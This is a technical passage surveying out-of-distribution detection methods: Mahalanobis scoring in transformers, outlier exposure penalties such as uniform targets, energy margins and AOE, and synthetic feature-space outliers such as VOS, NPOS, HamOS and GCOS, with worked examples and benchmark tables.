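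Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied requests to digital assistants in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. One of their datasets, CLINC150, has 150 known intents and a set of requests that match none of them. They fine-tuned each network on the known intents and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. At the threshold that caught 95% of outliers, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 6.8% of ID requests, compared with 16.4% for a convolutional network (FPR95 with outliers as the positive class). At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID requests, RoBERTa also accepted 7.3% of outliers, compared with 27.8% for the convolutional network (FPR95 with ID inputs as the positive class).

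The features of the two networks suggest why. In RoBERTa, the centres of the 150 intents were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0, compared with 0.35 in the convolutional network. The ID features were also close to their centres, so they varied little outside a limited set of directions. Outliers varied much more in the remaining directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights more heavily. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning, so pretraining alone did not produce it.

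RoBERTa still accepted outliers that were close to a known intent. For example, the assistant could send text messages, and RoBERTa wrongly accepted a request to read one. Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labeled an outlier even though the dataset has a weather intent.

For images, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, a near-outlier set. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC rose from a previous best of about 85% to 95.5%. They compared it with other networks pretrained on the same collection, ImageNet-21K:

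| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 90.95% | 95.53% |
| MLP-Mixer, which has no attention | 90.40% | 95.31% |
| Larger convolutional network (BiT R101x3) | 91.55% | 90.10% |
| Smaller convolutional network (BiT R50x1) | 87.01% | 81.71% |

The larger convolutional network was slightly more accurate than the transformer but worse at detection, so accuracy does not explain the transformer's advantage in detection. Attention is not necessary either, since MLP-Mixer did almost as well without it.

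Some of the gain may come from overlap, because ImageNet-21K includes many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels, which Fort and colleagues stopped early to match the first model's accuracy, reached 93.1%. Labels therefore seem to add about four points, though the unlabelled images could also have helped.

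A test on DNA avoids most of this overlap. Fort and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and used classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. Some overlap remained because the pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from other unfamiliar bacteria. The transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for a convolutional network, but still missed many outliers.

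More recent evidence also suggests that pretraining is the main source of the advantage. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a convolutional network with four vision transformers, all trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The transformers were more accurate but no better at detecting outliers on average across 21 detection methods and eight outlier sets. Four transformers are a small sample, but the result agrees with the MLP-Mixer comparison.

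### Features that leave out the difference

Larger language models still have this problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify the sentiment of film reviews and used Yelp reviews of businesses as outliers. The softmax baseline had an AUROC between 41% and 46%, depending on which token supplied the logits, which is worse than guessing. With CLINC150 as the ID data and requests outside its intents as the outliers, the same baseline reached 91% to 93%.

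This is probably because sentiment does not depend on whether a review is about a film or a restaurant. Training therefore does not require the features to preserve that difference, just as the network that only had to recognise cats did not need to separate them from dogs. Some of the difference may remain, though. CIDER, a training method that packs each class into a tight cluster, had an AUROC of 24.8% on the same task. Reversing its score would give 75.2%, so its features contained useful information even though the score tended to rank the two kinds of review in the wrong order.

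A language model can also detect outliers without classifying them. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, large language models work well as detectors even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on ID data can improve them. One method in the survey compares the probability of a text under the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

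Fine-tuning makes in-distribution (ID) text more probable, so an input with a high score is more likely to be ID. The pretrained model provides a rough estimate of what other text looks like, which ID data alone cannot provide. How useful this estimate is depends on how well the pretraining data cover the outliers. Like the wording-based score of Arora and colleagues, this score uses differences that a sentiment classifier can ignore.

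Fine-tuning can also make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and found that its original features already detected outliers well. After fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, detection declined on three of four outlier sets. In RoBERTa, by contrast, fine-tuning created the structure that made outliers detectable. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning strengthens the differences between known classes at the expense of other differences. This helps if the original features are poorly organised for the task, but it can discard useful information if they already separate the outliers. The effect of fine-tuning should therefore be tested for each model.

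### Near outliers in 2026

The hardest recent test of near outliers comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. At least two annotators checked each image, using image searches and model-generated descriptions. They confirmed 655 images as outliers, including one of a Denison barb, a small fish, originally labelled "electric ray". They returned 962 images to the in-distribution data and left out 980 ambiguous ones.

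Rozumnyi and colleagues tested combinations of eight trained classifiers and 21 detection scores. The best combination used DINOv3-7B, a vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and accepted 64.4% of the outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The best score for ResNet-50, a much smaller and older convolutional network, accepted 80.2%. Models that match images to class names did worse when they used only the names of the known classes, with error rates of 87% or more. No combination in the whole study had an error rate below 51%.

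These images are unusually difficult by design, because people had already mistaken each one for a known class. They also come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector cannot rely on photographic style to tell them apart. The training images were labelled in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, some classifiers have learned to accept these objects, and a better detection score can only partly correct that. The 64.4% figure is a good measure of how detectors handle such cases, but it likely overstates how often they would accept ordinary near outliers.

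Sekeh and Wisell (2026) analyse this difficulty in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, which covers models that place images and text in the same feature space. Their detector scores an image by its highest cosine similarity to any known class name. They prove that it works when ID images score far enough above outliers on average, relative to the spread of the scores. When the gap is too small, any threshold that keeps the ID images also accepts the outliers at nearly the same guaranteed rate.

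For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 and average 0.30 for ID images and 0.29 for outliers. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then accepts 87% of outliers. Sekeh and Wisell also prove that the scores overlap like this when the image features of the two groups are strongly aligned. Their result concerns scores based on similarity to class names, so another score computed from the same features could still differ between the groups.

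However, closeness to the training data does not explain every failure. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and tested the softmax baseline on several far-outlier sets. The AUROC was 98.3% on textures but only 65.4% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. A detector's results on one kind of far outlier are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. ViM, which also uses the model's features, raised the AUROC on digits to 79.1%, still below its 81.7% on CIFAR-10, the near-outlier set.

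## Outlier exposure: a penalty learned from real outliers

The networks in the toy experiment had an output for outliers, but no training example carried that label. Outlier exposure adds real outliers to the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues, who published the method in 2019, gathered a large set of images or texts from outside the known classes, called auxiliary outliers, and trained the classifier to be uncertain about them.

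### The uniform-target penalty

The training loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first part of the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on ID data. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities for an auxiliary outlier and the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

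If a three-class classifier gives an auxiliary outlier the logits (2, 0, 0), the probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The penalty is 1.57 before weighting, and its minimum is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, reached when all three probabilities are equal. The derivative of the unweighted penalty with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/3$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits changes them to (1.77, 0.11, 0.11) and lowers the top probability to 0.72.

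A network flexible enough to minimise the loss separately at every input would output

$$p_k(x) = w(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1-w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an ID input, and $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{aux}}$ are the densities of the two training sets. The network therefore learns to compare two densities, which it cannot do from ID data alone. But the comparison is with the auxiliary outliers, not with the outliers that will arrive in use. Where neither training set has any inputs, the loss does not constrain $w$ at all.

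For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned trained networks with $\lambda = 0.5$ and used the softmax score. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the average false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, they used Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were convolutional or recurrent.

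Fine-tuning with outliers reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the CIFAR-10 classification error from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error to 4.26% and gave a lower false-alarm rate (6.15%), but took more time and memory.

### An outlier class or an energy margin

A second penalty is the ordinary cross-entropy on auxiliary outliers, each labelled $K+1$. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) pairs this penalty with a score based on the probability of the outlier class. With this penalty, each auxiliary outlier pushes the outlier logit up, which counters the downward push from ID examples. GROD also combines an ordinary loss with a weighted outlier penalty, but its outliers are synthetic.

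Uniform targets move outliers towards the area of feature space where the regions of the known classes meet, and a threshold on the score then decides how much of that area to reject. An outlier class has its own region instead. If the final layer is linear, that region is convex, and the network has to map all the auxiliary outliers into it. The network then accepts any new outlier whose features fall outside that region.

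In principle, an outlier class could help a detector avoid rejecting ambiguous ID images. A photograph that clearly belongs to the ID data but could show either a cat or a dog has a low top probability, so a detector that uses the softmax score may reject it. The probability of the outlier class can stay low for such an image. In practice, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with an outlier class detected outliers less well than those trained with uniform targets.

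Liu and colleagues proposed a third penalty, which sets margins on the energy score $s$:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{in}} - s(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\max(0,\, s(x') - m_{\text{out}})^2\big]$$

Here $m_{\text{in}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = 23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = 5$, for example, an ID input that scores 20 incurs a penalty of 9, and so does an outlier that scores 8. An outlier that scores 5 or less incurs no penalty. The penalty depends only on the overall size of the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers the energy score by 10 without changing the class probabilities, so the boundaries between the known classes need not move.

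At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, networks trained with uniform targets accepted an average of 8.5% of outliers for CIFAR-10 and 58.1% for CIFAR-100. Training with the energy margin reduced these shares to 3.3% and 47.6%. Some of this gain may come from the score rather than the training. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, trained a CIFAR-100 network with uniform targets and lowered its error on far outliers from 54.8% to 50.6% just by replacing the softmax score with the energy score.

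In tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy margin slightly lowered classification error on CIFAR-10 (from 5.16% to 4.87%) and slightly raised it on CIFAR-100 (from 24.04% to 24.58%). *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) argues that both the uniform-target and energy penalties can conflict with classification. One likely reason is that known classes and outliers share features. If an auxiliary outlier looks like a truck, lowering its truck logit can also lower the truck logit of real trucks.

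Outlier exposure may do more harm on shifted images of known classes, such as a dog in a raincoat. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without, and the exposed network generalised less well under covariate shift.

### Softer targets: the AOE method

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets are too severe. For an auxiliary outlier with logits $z$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the difference between two logits to

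$$(z_i - z_j) - \eta\,(p_i - p_j)$$

The larger logit also has the larger probability, so the difference between the logits shrinks, from 2 to 1.66 in the three-class example. Wan and colleagues give the example of a school bus as an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. Uniform targets train the network to treat the bus as no more like a truck than like a cat.

The AOE paper also gives a theorem meant to show why uniform targets harm detection. The theorem sets an upper bound on the gap between the average softmax scores of ID inputs and outliers. However, if the ID scores are held fixed and the remainder term is ignored, the bound is highest when the outliers' logits are all equal, which is what uniform targets aim for. The theorem therefore doesn't show that uniform targets are worse, and the evidence for AOE comes from its experiments.

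AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, $\text{softmax}(z/T)$, with temperature $T \ge 1$. With $T = 2$, the logits (2, 0, 0) give a target of (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), where the first class still has the highest probability. One penalty pulls the target towards the uniform distribution, and another pulls the network's prediction towards the target. The network can learn $T$ together with its weights, and the detector does not use $T$ after training.

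Wan and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on OpenOOD v1.5. The detection rows below report FPR95 in percent, with ID inputs as the positive class. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| | No outliers | Uniform targets | Outlier class | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near outliers | 48.2 | 19.8 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far outliers | 31.7 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
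| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, near outliers | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far outliers | 58.7 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-200, near outliers | 54.8 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far outliers | 35.4 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet-200, accuracy | 86.4 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 86.5 |

The outlier class did better than uniform targets in four of the six detection tests, so the earlier conclusion against it does not hold in general. However, it was the least accurate option on both CIFAR datasets.

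AOE had the lowest error in all six tests, but most of its gains over uniform targets were only one to three points. The exception was CIFAR-100 with far outliers, where ResNet-18's error fell by 8.7 points. With WideResNet, another convolutional network, the same gain was only 1.3 points. Random soft targets, which carry no information about which class an outlier resembles, lowered the ResNet-18 error to 50.2%. About half of the 8.7-point gain may therefore be unrelated to preserving resemblances, although results varied considerably between runs. Wan and colleagues add that AOE helps less when the auxiliary outliers resemble none of the known classes, because its targets are then close to uniform.

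### Dependence on the collected outliers

The table also shows how much the benefit of outlier exposure depends on the choice of auxiliary outliers. For CIFAR-100, uniform targets reduced the error by 24 points on near outliers but by only 4 on far outliers. The auxiliary outliers were 597 classes of object photographs from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets. The far test sets contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, the auxiliary outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes, and exposure to them barely changed the results. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped on most of their test sets but not on handwritten digits.

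*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) formalises the problem by giving auxiliary and real outliers separate distributions. Training minimises the risk on the auxiliary distribution, while a user cares about the risk on the real one. The paper's method, DAL, trains on the worst case among distributions close to the auxiliary one. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Wan and colleagues, DAL had a lower error than uniform targets on far outliers (47.3%) but a higher error on near outliers (35.3%). *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) instead extrapolates from the collected outliers to cover more of the space around them.

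Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen outlier exposure fail on near outliers. They trained a classifier to recognize 365 kinds of scene, using auxiliary images from ImageNet's larger collection. The classifier's average false-alarm rate fell from 63.5% to 28.2%, but it stayed at about 87% on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 78.5% after exposure to ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% after exposure to 30, and adding more classes barely helped. Detection was almost as good with only 50,000 of the web photographs. Noisy copies of the training images did not work as outliers, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

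Auxiliary outliers don't always have to resemble the test outliers. When a house-number classifier was trained with natural photographs as outliers, its false-alarm rate in detecting icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For harder ID data, outliers close to the known classes seem to help. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared house numbers, CIFAR-10 images and generated near outliers as auxiliary data for CIFAR-100 networks, with Tiny ImageNet as the test, and its results support training on near outliers. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest test outliers improved while detection of noise became slightly worse. Karzanov and Detyniecki use outlier exposure with artificial outliers, which they place just outside the ID data.

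### A few images from the right classes

If a user knows which outliers to expect, very few examples of them can be enough. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with a convolutional front end on CIFAR-100, froze its features and trained a new linear classifier on them. The classifier had 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which served as outliers. The detection score was the total probability the classifier assigned to the 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

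With one image per outlier class, the training set had 50,000 ID images and ten outliers. Fort and colleagues repeated each outlier 500 times so that all classes had equal weight. The AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 96.2% for the Mahalanobis score without outliers. Ten images per outlier class raised it to 99.5%. Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%.

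Much of the detection performance came from the features. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave an AUROC of only 88.7%. On the DNA task, where outliers are harder to separate, ten sequences from each outlier class raised the AUROC from about 77% to 86%.

Even the names of the outlier classes can improve detection. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had an AUROC of 69.5% when it compared each image with only the CIFAR-100 class names. Adding the names of the ten outlier classes, from CIFAR-10, raised the AUROC to 94.7%.

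In all these tests the known outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, so the results don't show that the detector would recognise a new kind of outlier. They are relevant to a system that repeatedly receives the same kinds of outlier. Fort and colleagues suggest adding each outlier to the training set once someone has identified it.

### Keeping auxiliary and test outliers apart

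A benchmark for detecting unknown outliers has to prevent this overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues required the auxiliary and test datasets to be disjoint, but disjoint datasets can still share a source or a style, as the 597 auxiliary classes and Tiny ImageNet do.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its benchmark covers 158 time-series datasets, including heart recordings, sound and body movement. Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data, with datasets of the same type as near outliers and datasets of other types as far outliers. A detector tested on near outliers may train only on far outliers, and vice versa. For example, if a classifier of heart recordings will be tested on outliers from other heart datasets, its training outliers must come from other types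 of data, such as sound or movement.

Standard outlier exposure did badly under this rule. In the multivariate datasets, it accepted 76.1% of near outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, compared with 62.5% for the softmax score without auxiliary data. The softmax score is itself a poor choice for these data. Lunardi and colleagues reduced the rate to 13.3% by using a version of the Mahalanobis distance to score a network trained only to separate ID data from auxiliary outliers.

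Their own method, HyperTF, adds a penalty that separates the features of auxiliary outliers from those of ID data. On the same datasets, this penalty lowered the error on near outliers from 6.1% to 4.9% but raised the error on far outliers from 3.3% to 4.2%. The error on far outliers probably rose because the rule leaves a smaller and less varied auxiliary set for the far test. When Lunardi and colleagues added variety with MixOE, a method that blends outliers with ID inputs, that error fell to 3.0%.

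## Synthetic outliers in feature space: VOS and its successors

Outlier exposure needs a collection of real outliers, and its benefit depends on what that collection contains. Several later methods construct outliers from the ID data instead. Those that use the least compute generate feature vectors, which have far fewer dimensions than images. *VOS* (Du, Wang et al., 2022) introduced an influential early example, virtual outlier synthesis.

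### How VOS works

Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and classify it, but it also works for ordinary classifiers. Each training step includes four operations:

1. Take the features of recent training examples, up to 1,000 per class, and fit a Gaussian to each class. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis score.
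2. Draw 10,000 feature vectors from each Gaussian.
3. Keep the least likely vector for each class, which is the one at the greatest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean.
4. Compute the energy score of the ID features and the synthetic outliers. A small extra network converts this score into a probability $q$ that the input is ID, and training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[-\log (1-q(v))\big]$$

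VOS adds this loss to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.1. It does so only after two thirds of training, because the early features are too disorganised for a useful Gaussian fit. After training, $q$ is the detection score.

Suppose each feature is a single number. Class A has the features 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6, and class B has 5.4, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.6. The means are 2 and 6, and the shared standard deviation is 0.4. Among 10,000 samples from the Gaussian for A, the least likely one is typically about four standard deviations from the mean, near 0.4 or 3.6.

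Suppose also that the final layer gives A the logit $4 - z$ and B the logit $z - 4$. The training examples then have energy scores between 1.46 and 2.61. The outlier at 3.6, between the classes, scores only 0.77, so a threshold can reject it. The outlier at 0.4 scores 3.60, so it looks more ID-like than any training example.

Retraining the final layer alone cannot solve this. When that layer is linear, the energy score is a convex function of the features, so its value at 2 cannot exceed the average of its values at 0.4 and 3.6. The extra network can solve it by accepting only the middle range of scores. If the network initially gives the outlier at 0.4 a $q$ of 0.6, that outlier's loss is 0.92, and the loss falls to 0.11 once $q$ reaches 0.1.

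The same geometry may explain why an outlier class worked poorly here. When Du and colleagues labelled the synthetic outliers as class $K+1$, the share of real outliers that the detector accepted rose from 47.5% to 65.3%. (These figures and the other FPR95 values below treat ID inputs as the positive class.) The region of a linear outlier class is also convex, so if it contains outliers on opposite sides of a cluster, it also contains the cluster's middle. Du and colleagues suggest instead that the additional class made classification harder.

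VOS compared well with the methods of its time. For a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, it lowered FPR95 from 56.9% with the energy score to 47.5%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. But *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) later reported an average FPR95 of 42.4% for VOS on CIFAR-10, worse than the softmax baseline (32.2%), with wide variation between runs.

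### What the Gaussian assumption costs

A Gaussian has a single peak, but a class may have several clusters. Suppose half of a class's features lie close to 1 and the other half close to 3. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks in the empty gap between them. VOS would place its outliers near −2 and 6, never in the gap, where a real outlier could easily fall.

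Another problem is that VOS uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it places outliers about as far from the mean of a narrow class as from the mean of a wide one. If two classes of equal size have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, the shared standard deviation is 0.72, and VOS places outliers about 2.9 from each mean. That distance is 14 standard deviations for the narrow class. In the wide class, if its features are Gaussian, 0.4% of ordinary examples lie at least that far from the mean.

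The least likely sample is also much less extreme in many dimensions than in one. The PASCAL VOC detector's features have 1,024 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a typical Gaussian sample has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples has a distance of only about 34.7. Real features usually vary more in distance than Gaussian samples do, so some ID examples are probably further from the mean than the synthetic outliers. This is consistent with a plot by Li and Zhang in which some VOS outliers lie inside the ID clusters.

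### Nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian model of each class with distances between training examples. NPOS scales every feature vector to length 1, then measures the distance from each example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class, with $k = 300$ for CIFAR-10. A large distance means the example lies in a sparse area.

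NPOS selects the most isolated examples, 200 per class for CIFAR-10, and adds random noise to each one many times to create candidate outliers. For each example, it keeps the candidate with the largest nearest-neighbour distance. In the class with features close to 1 and 3, a candidate at 2 is far from both groups, so NPOS can put an outlier in the gap.

NPOS also trains with a different classification loss, which pulls each feature vector towards a prototype of its class. Tao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a CLIP vision transformer that they fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average FPR95 over four outlier sets:

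| | Cross-entropy loss | Prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian outliers (VOS) | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour outliers (NPOS) | 17.9% | 5.8% |

The new outliers lowered FPR95 by about one point with cross-entropy but by nine points with the prototype loss. Nearest-neighbour distances probably indicate a class's boundary more accurately when its features are tightly packed.

NPOS's advantage was smaller on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where it averaged 37.9% and VOS with the prototype loss averaged 41.3%. NPOS was about seven points worse on both scene datasets. Li and Zhang later found that VOS did better than NPOS on ImageNet with a convolutional network (46.0% against 50.4%). Dropping the Gaussian assumption therefore doesn't guarantee better detection.

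### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

NPOS outliers stay close to individual training examples and can bunch together. Li and Zhang's method, HamOS, instead moves each outlier through feature space in steps and keeps the points it reaches.

HamOS works on feature vectors of length 1, which lie on a sphere. It pairs each class with its four nearest classes and, for each pair, starts a path at the midpoint between the two class centres. It measures how unusual a point is by averaging the point's distances to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in each of the two classes.

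Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, treats the point as a moving particle. HamOS gives the particle a random push and simulates three small steps, during which it accelerates towards more unusual positions. An acceptance test then determines whether HamOS keeps the new position. Over many rounds, the particle would visit points in proportion to how unusual they are, so a point with an average distance of 1.2 would be 1.5 times as likely as one with 0.8. HamOS stops after five rounds because its purpose is to collect varied outliers. With ten classes, this gives up to 200 outliers per training step.

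HamOS also rejects any point whose highest class probability is more than about 11% above that of the starting point. These probabilities compare the known classes with one another, so the rule mostly confines outliers to areas where no class clearly dominates. HamOS would probably reject an outlier on the outer side of a cluster, like the one at 0.4 in the earlier example.

Li and Zhang fine-tuned convolutional networks and reported these average FPR95 values:

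| ID data | CIDER, no outliers | VOS | NPOS | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.3% | 42.4% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 58.6% | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet | 46.3% | 46.0% | 50.4% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline improvement of 27% on CIFAR-10 is a relative reduction from the NPOS figure, equal to 3.9 percentage points. CIDER is a more informative comparison because HamOS uses the same loss to pack classes tightly. HamOS adds synthetic outliers and a separate classification layer, which together reduced FPR95 relative to CIDER by 5.8, 3.0 and 1.7 points on the three datasets. The CIFAR tests used only far outliers (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes), so these gains may not carry over to near outliers.

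### Outliers at a controlled distance

Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), by Karzanov and Detyniecki, sets the outliers' distance explicitly. For each class, it finds the main directions that explain 90% of the variance and creates outliers along the remaining directions, where ID features vary little. It starts at the class mean and moves outwards until the squared Mahalanobis distance is between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID features.

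In a two-dimensional Gaussian cluster with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 along its two axes, the first axis explains 97% of the variance, so GCOS moves along the second. The 95th and 99th percentiles of the squared distance are 5.99 and 9.21. GCOS therefore places outliers between $0.5\sqrt{5.99} = 1.22$ and $0.5\sqrt{9.21} = 1.52$ from the centre, on either side.

These outliers are no more extreme in total distance than the outermost 5% of ID features, but their direction makes them very unusual when the feature space has many dimensions. In a 128-dimensional Gaussian, the same percentiles correspond to distances of about 12.5 and 13. If GCOS moves along a single direction, the outlier is more than 12 standard deviations out in that direction, whereas ID features rarely go beyond 3. A VOS outlier in the same space has a total distance of about 14, but this is spread over all directions,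 at about 1.2 standard deviations in each. Mahalanobis distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a synthetic outlier is to recognise.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four tasks with outliers from the same domain as the ID data. The outliers were digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective industrial products and photographs of other eye diseases. The coloured digits still belong to known classes, so that task is closer to covariate shift than to the detection of unknown classes. The table shows FPR95:

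| | No synthetic outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 32.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| Dog breeds | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Industrial products | 27.7% | 70.8% | 23.1% | 3.1% |
| Eye diseases | 81.5% | 80.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% |

The five-run means are a better guide than the main results, and they show a much less clear advantage over VOS. Average AUROC across the four tasks falls from 93.5% in the main results to 91.4%, slightly below the 92.0% of NCIS, a competing method that generates images. Karzanov and Detyniecki don't give five-run means for VOS or NCIS, so the ranking remains uncertain. The dog test also has only 100 ID images, so about five of them determine the threshold.

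GCOS did worse than VOS on a standard near-outlier test. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 was 49.0% with VOS, 56.5% with GCOS outliers and the VOS loss, and 72.5% with the full GCOS method. The order was the same when the two datasets switched roles. GCOS outliers tend to lie on the outer sides of neighbouring classes, while the features of near outliers for CIFAR may more often lie between the classes. On ImageNet-100, the two methods were almost equal, at 27.6% for GCOS and 28.4% for VOS.

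### Too near or too far

All these methods assume that outliers close to the boundary of the ID data are the most useful for training. If class A is the only class, for example, the ID features lie between 1.4 and 2.6. With a synthetic outlier at 10, a detector can place its boundary anywhere between 2.6 and 10 and may accept a real outlier at 4. A synthetic outlier at 3.6 narrows that range to between 2.6 and 3.6. But an outlier at 2.5 lies among the ID examples, so the detector can reject it only by also rejecting some of them.

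As in outlier exposure, the detector learns to compare the density of the ID features with that of the synthetic outliers. If training weights the two groups equally, it favors neither accepting nor rejecting an input where the densities are equal.

Du and colleagues compared several kinds of artificial outlier on the PASCAL VOC detector. Without outliers, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.7%. Training on outliers that were too near the ID data reduced AUROC, to 68.0% with ID features plus added noise and to 63.5% with image regions that the detector had proposed but that contained no known object. Pure Gaussian noise, though easy to tell apart from ID features, raised AUROC to 86.0%, a gain nearly half as large as that of VOS, which reached 88.7%.

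The evidence for an exact best distance is weaker. When Du and colleagues raised the number of least likely samples that VOS keeps from one to ten, AUROC fell from 83.4% to 74.3%. The outliers' distance is unlikely to explain this decline, because in a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian the tenth least likely sample is about 34.2 from the mean, compared with 34.7 for the least likely. FPR95 also rose and fell irregularly over the same range, and the test outliers were PASCAL VOC images with added noise, not unknown objects.

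Tao and colleagues varied the number of noisy candidates from which NPOS picks the most remote one. FPR95 was 19.3% with 600 candidates, 5.8% with 1,000 and 10.6% with 1,400. Adding candidates pushes the selected outlier only slightly further out, so distance probably doesn't explain these changes either.

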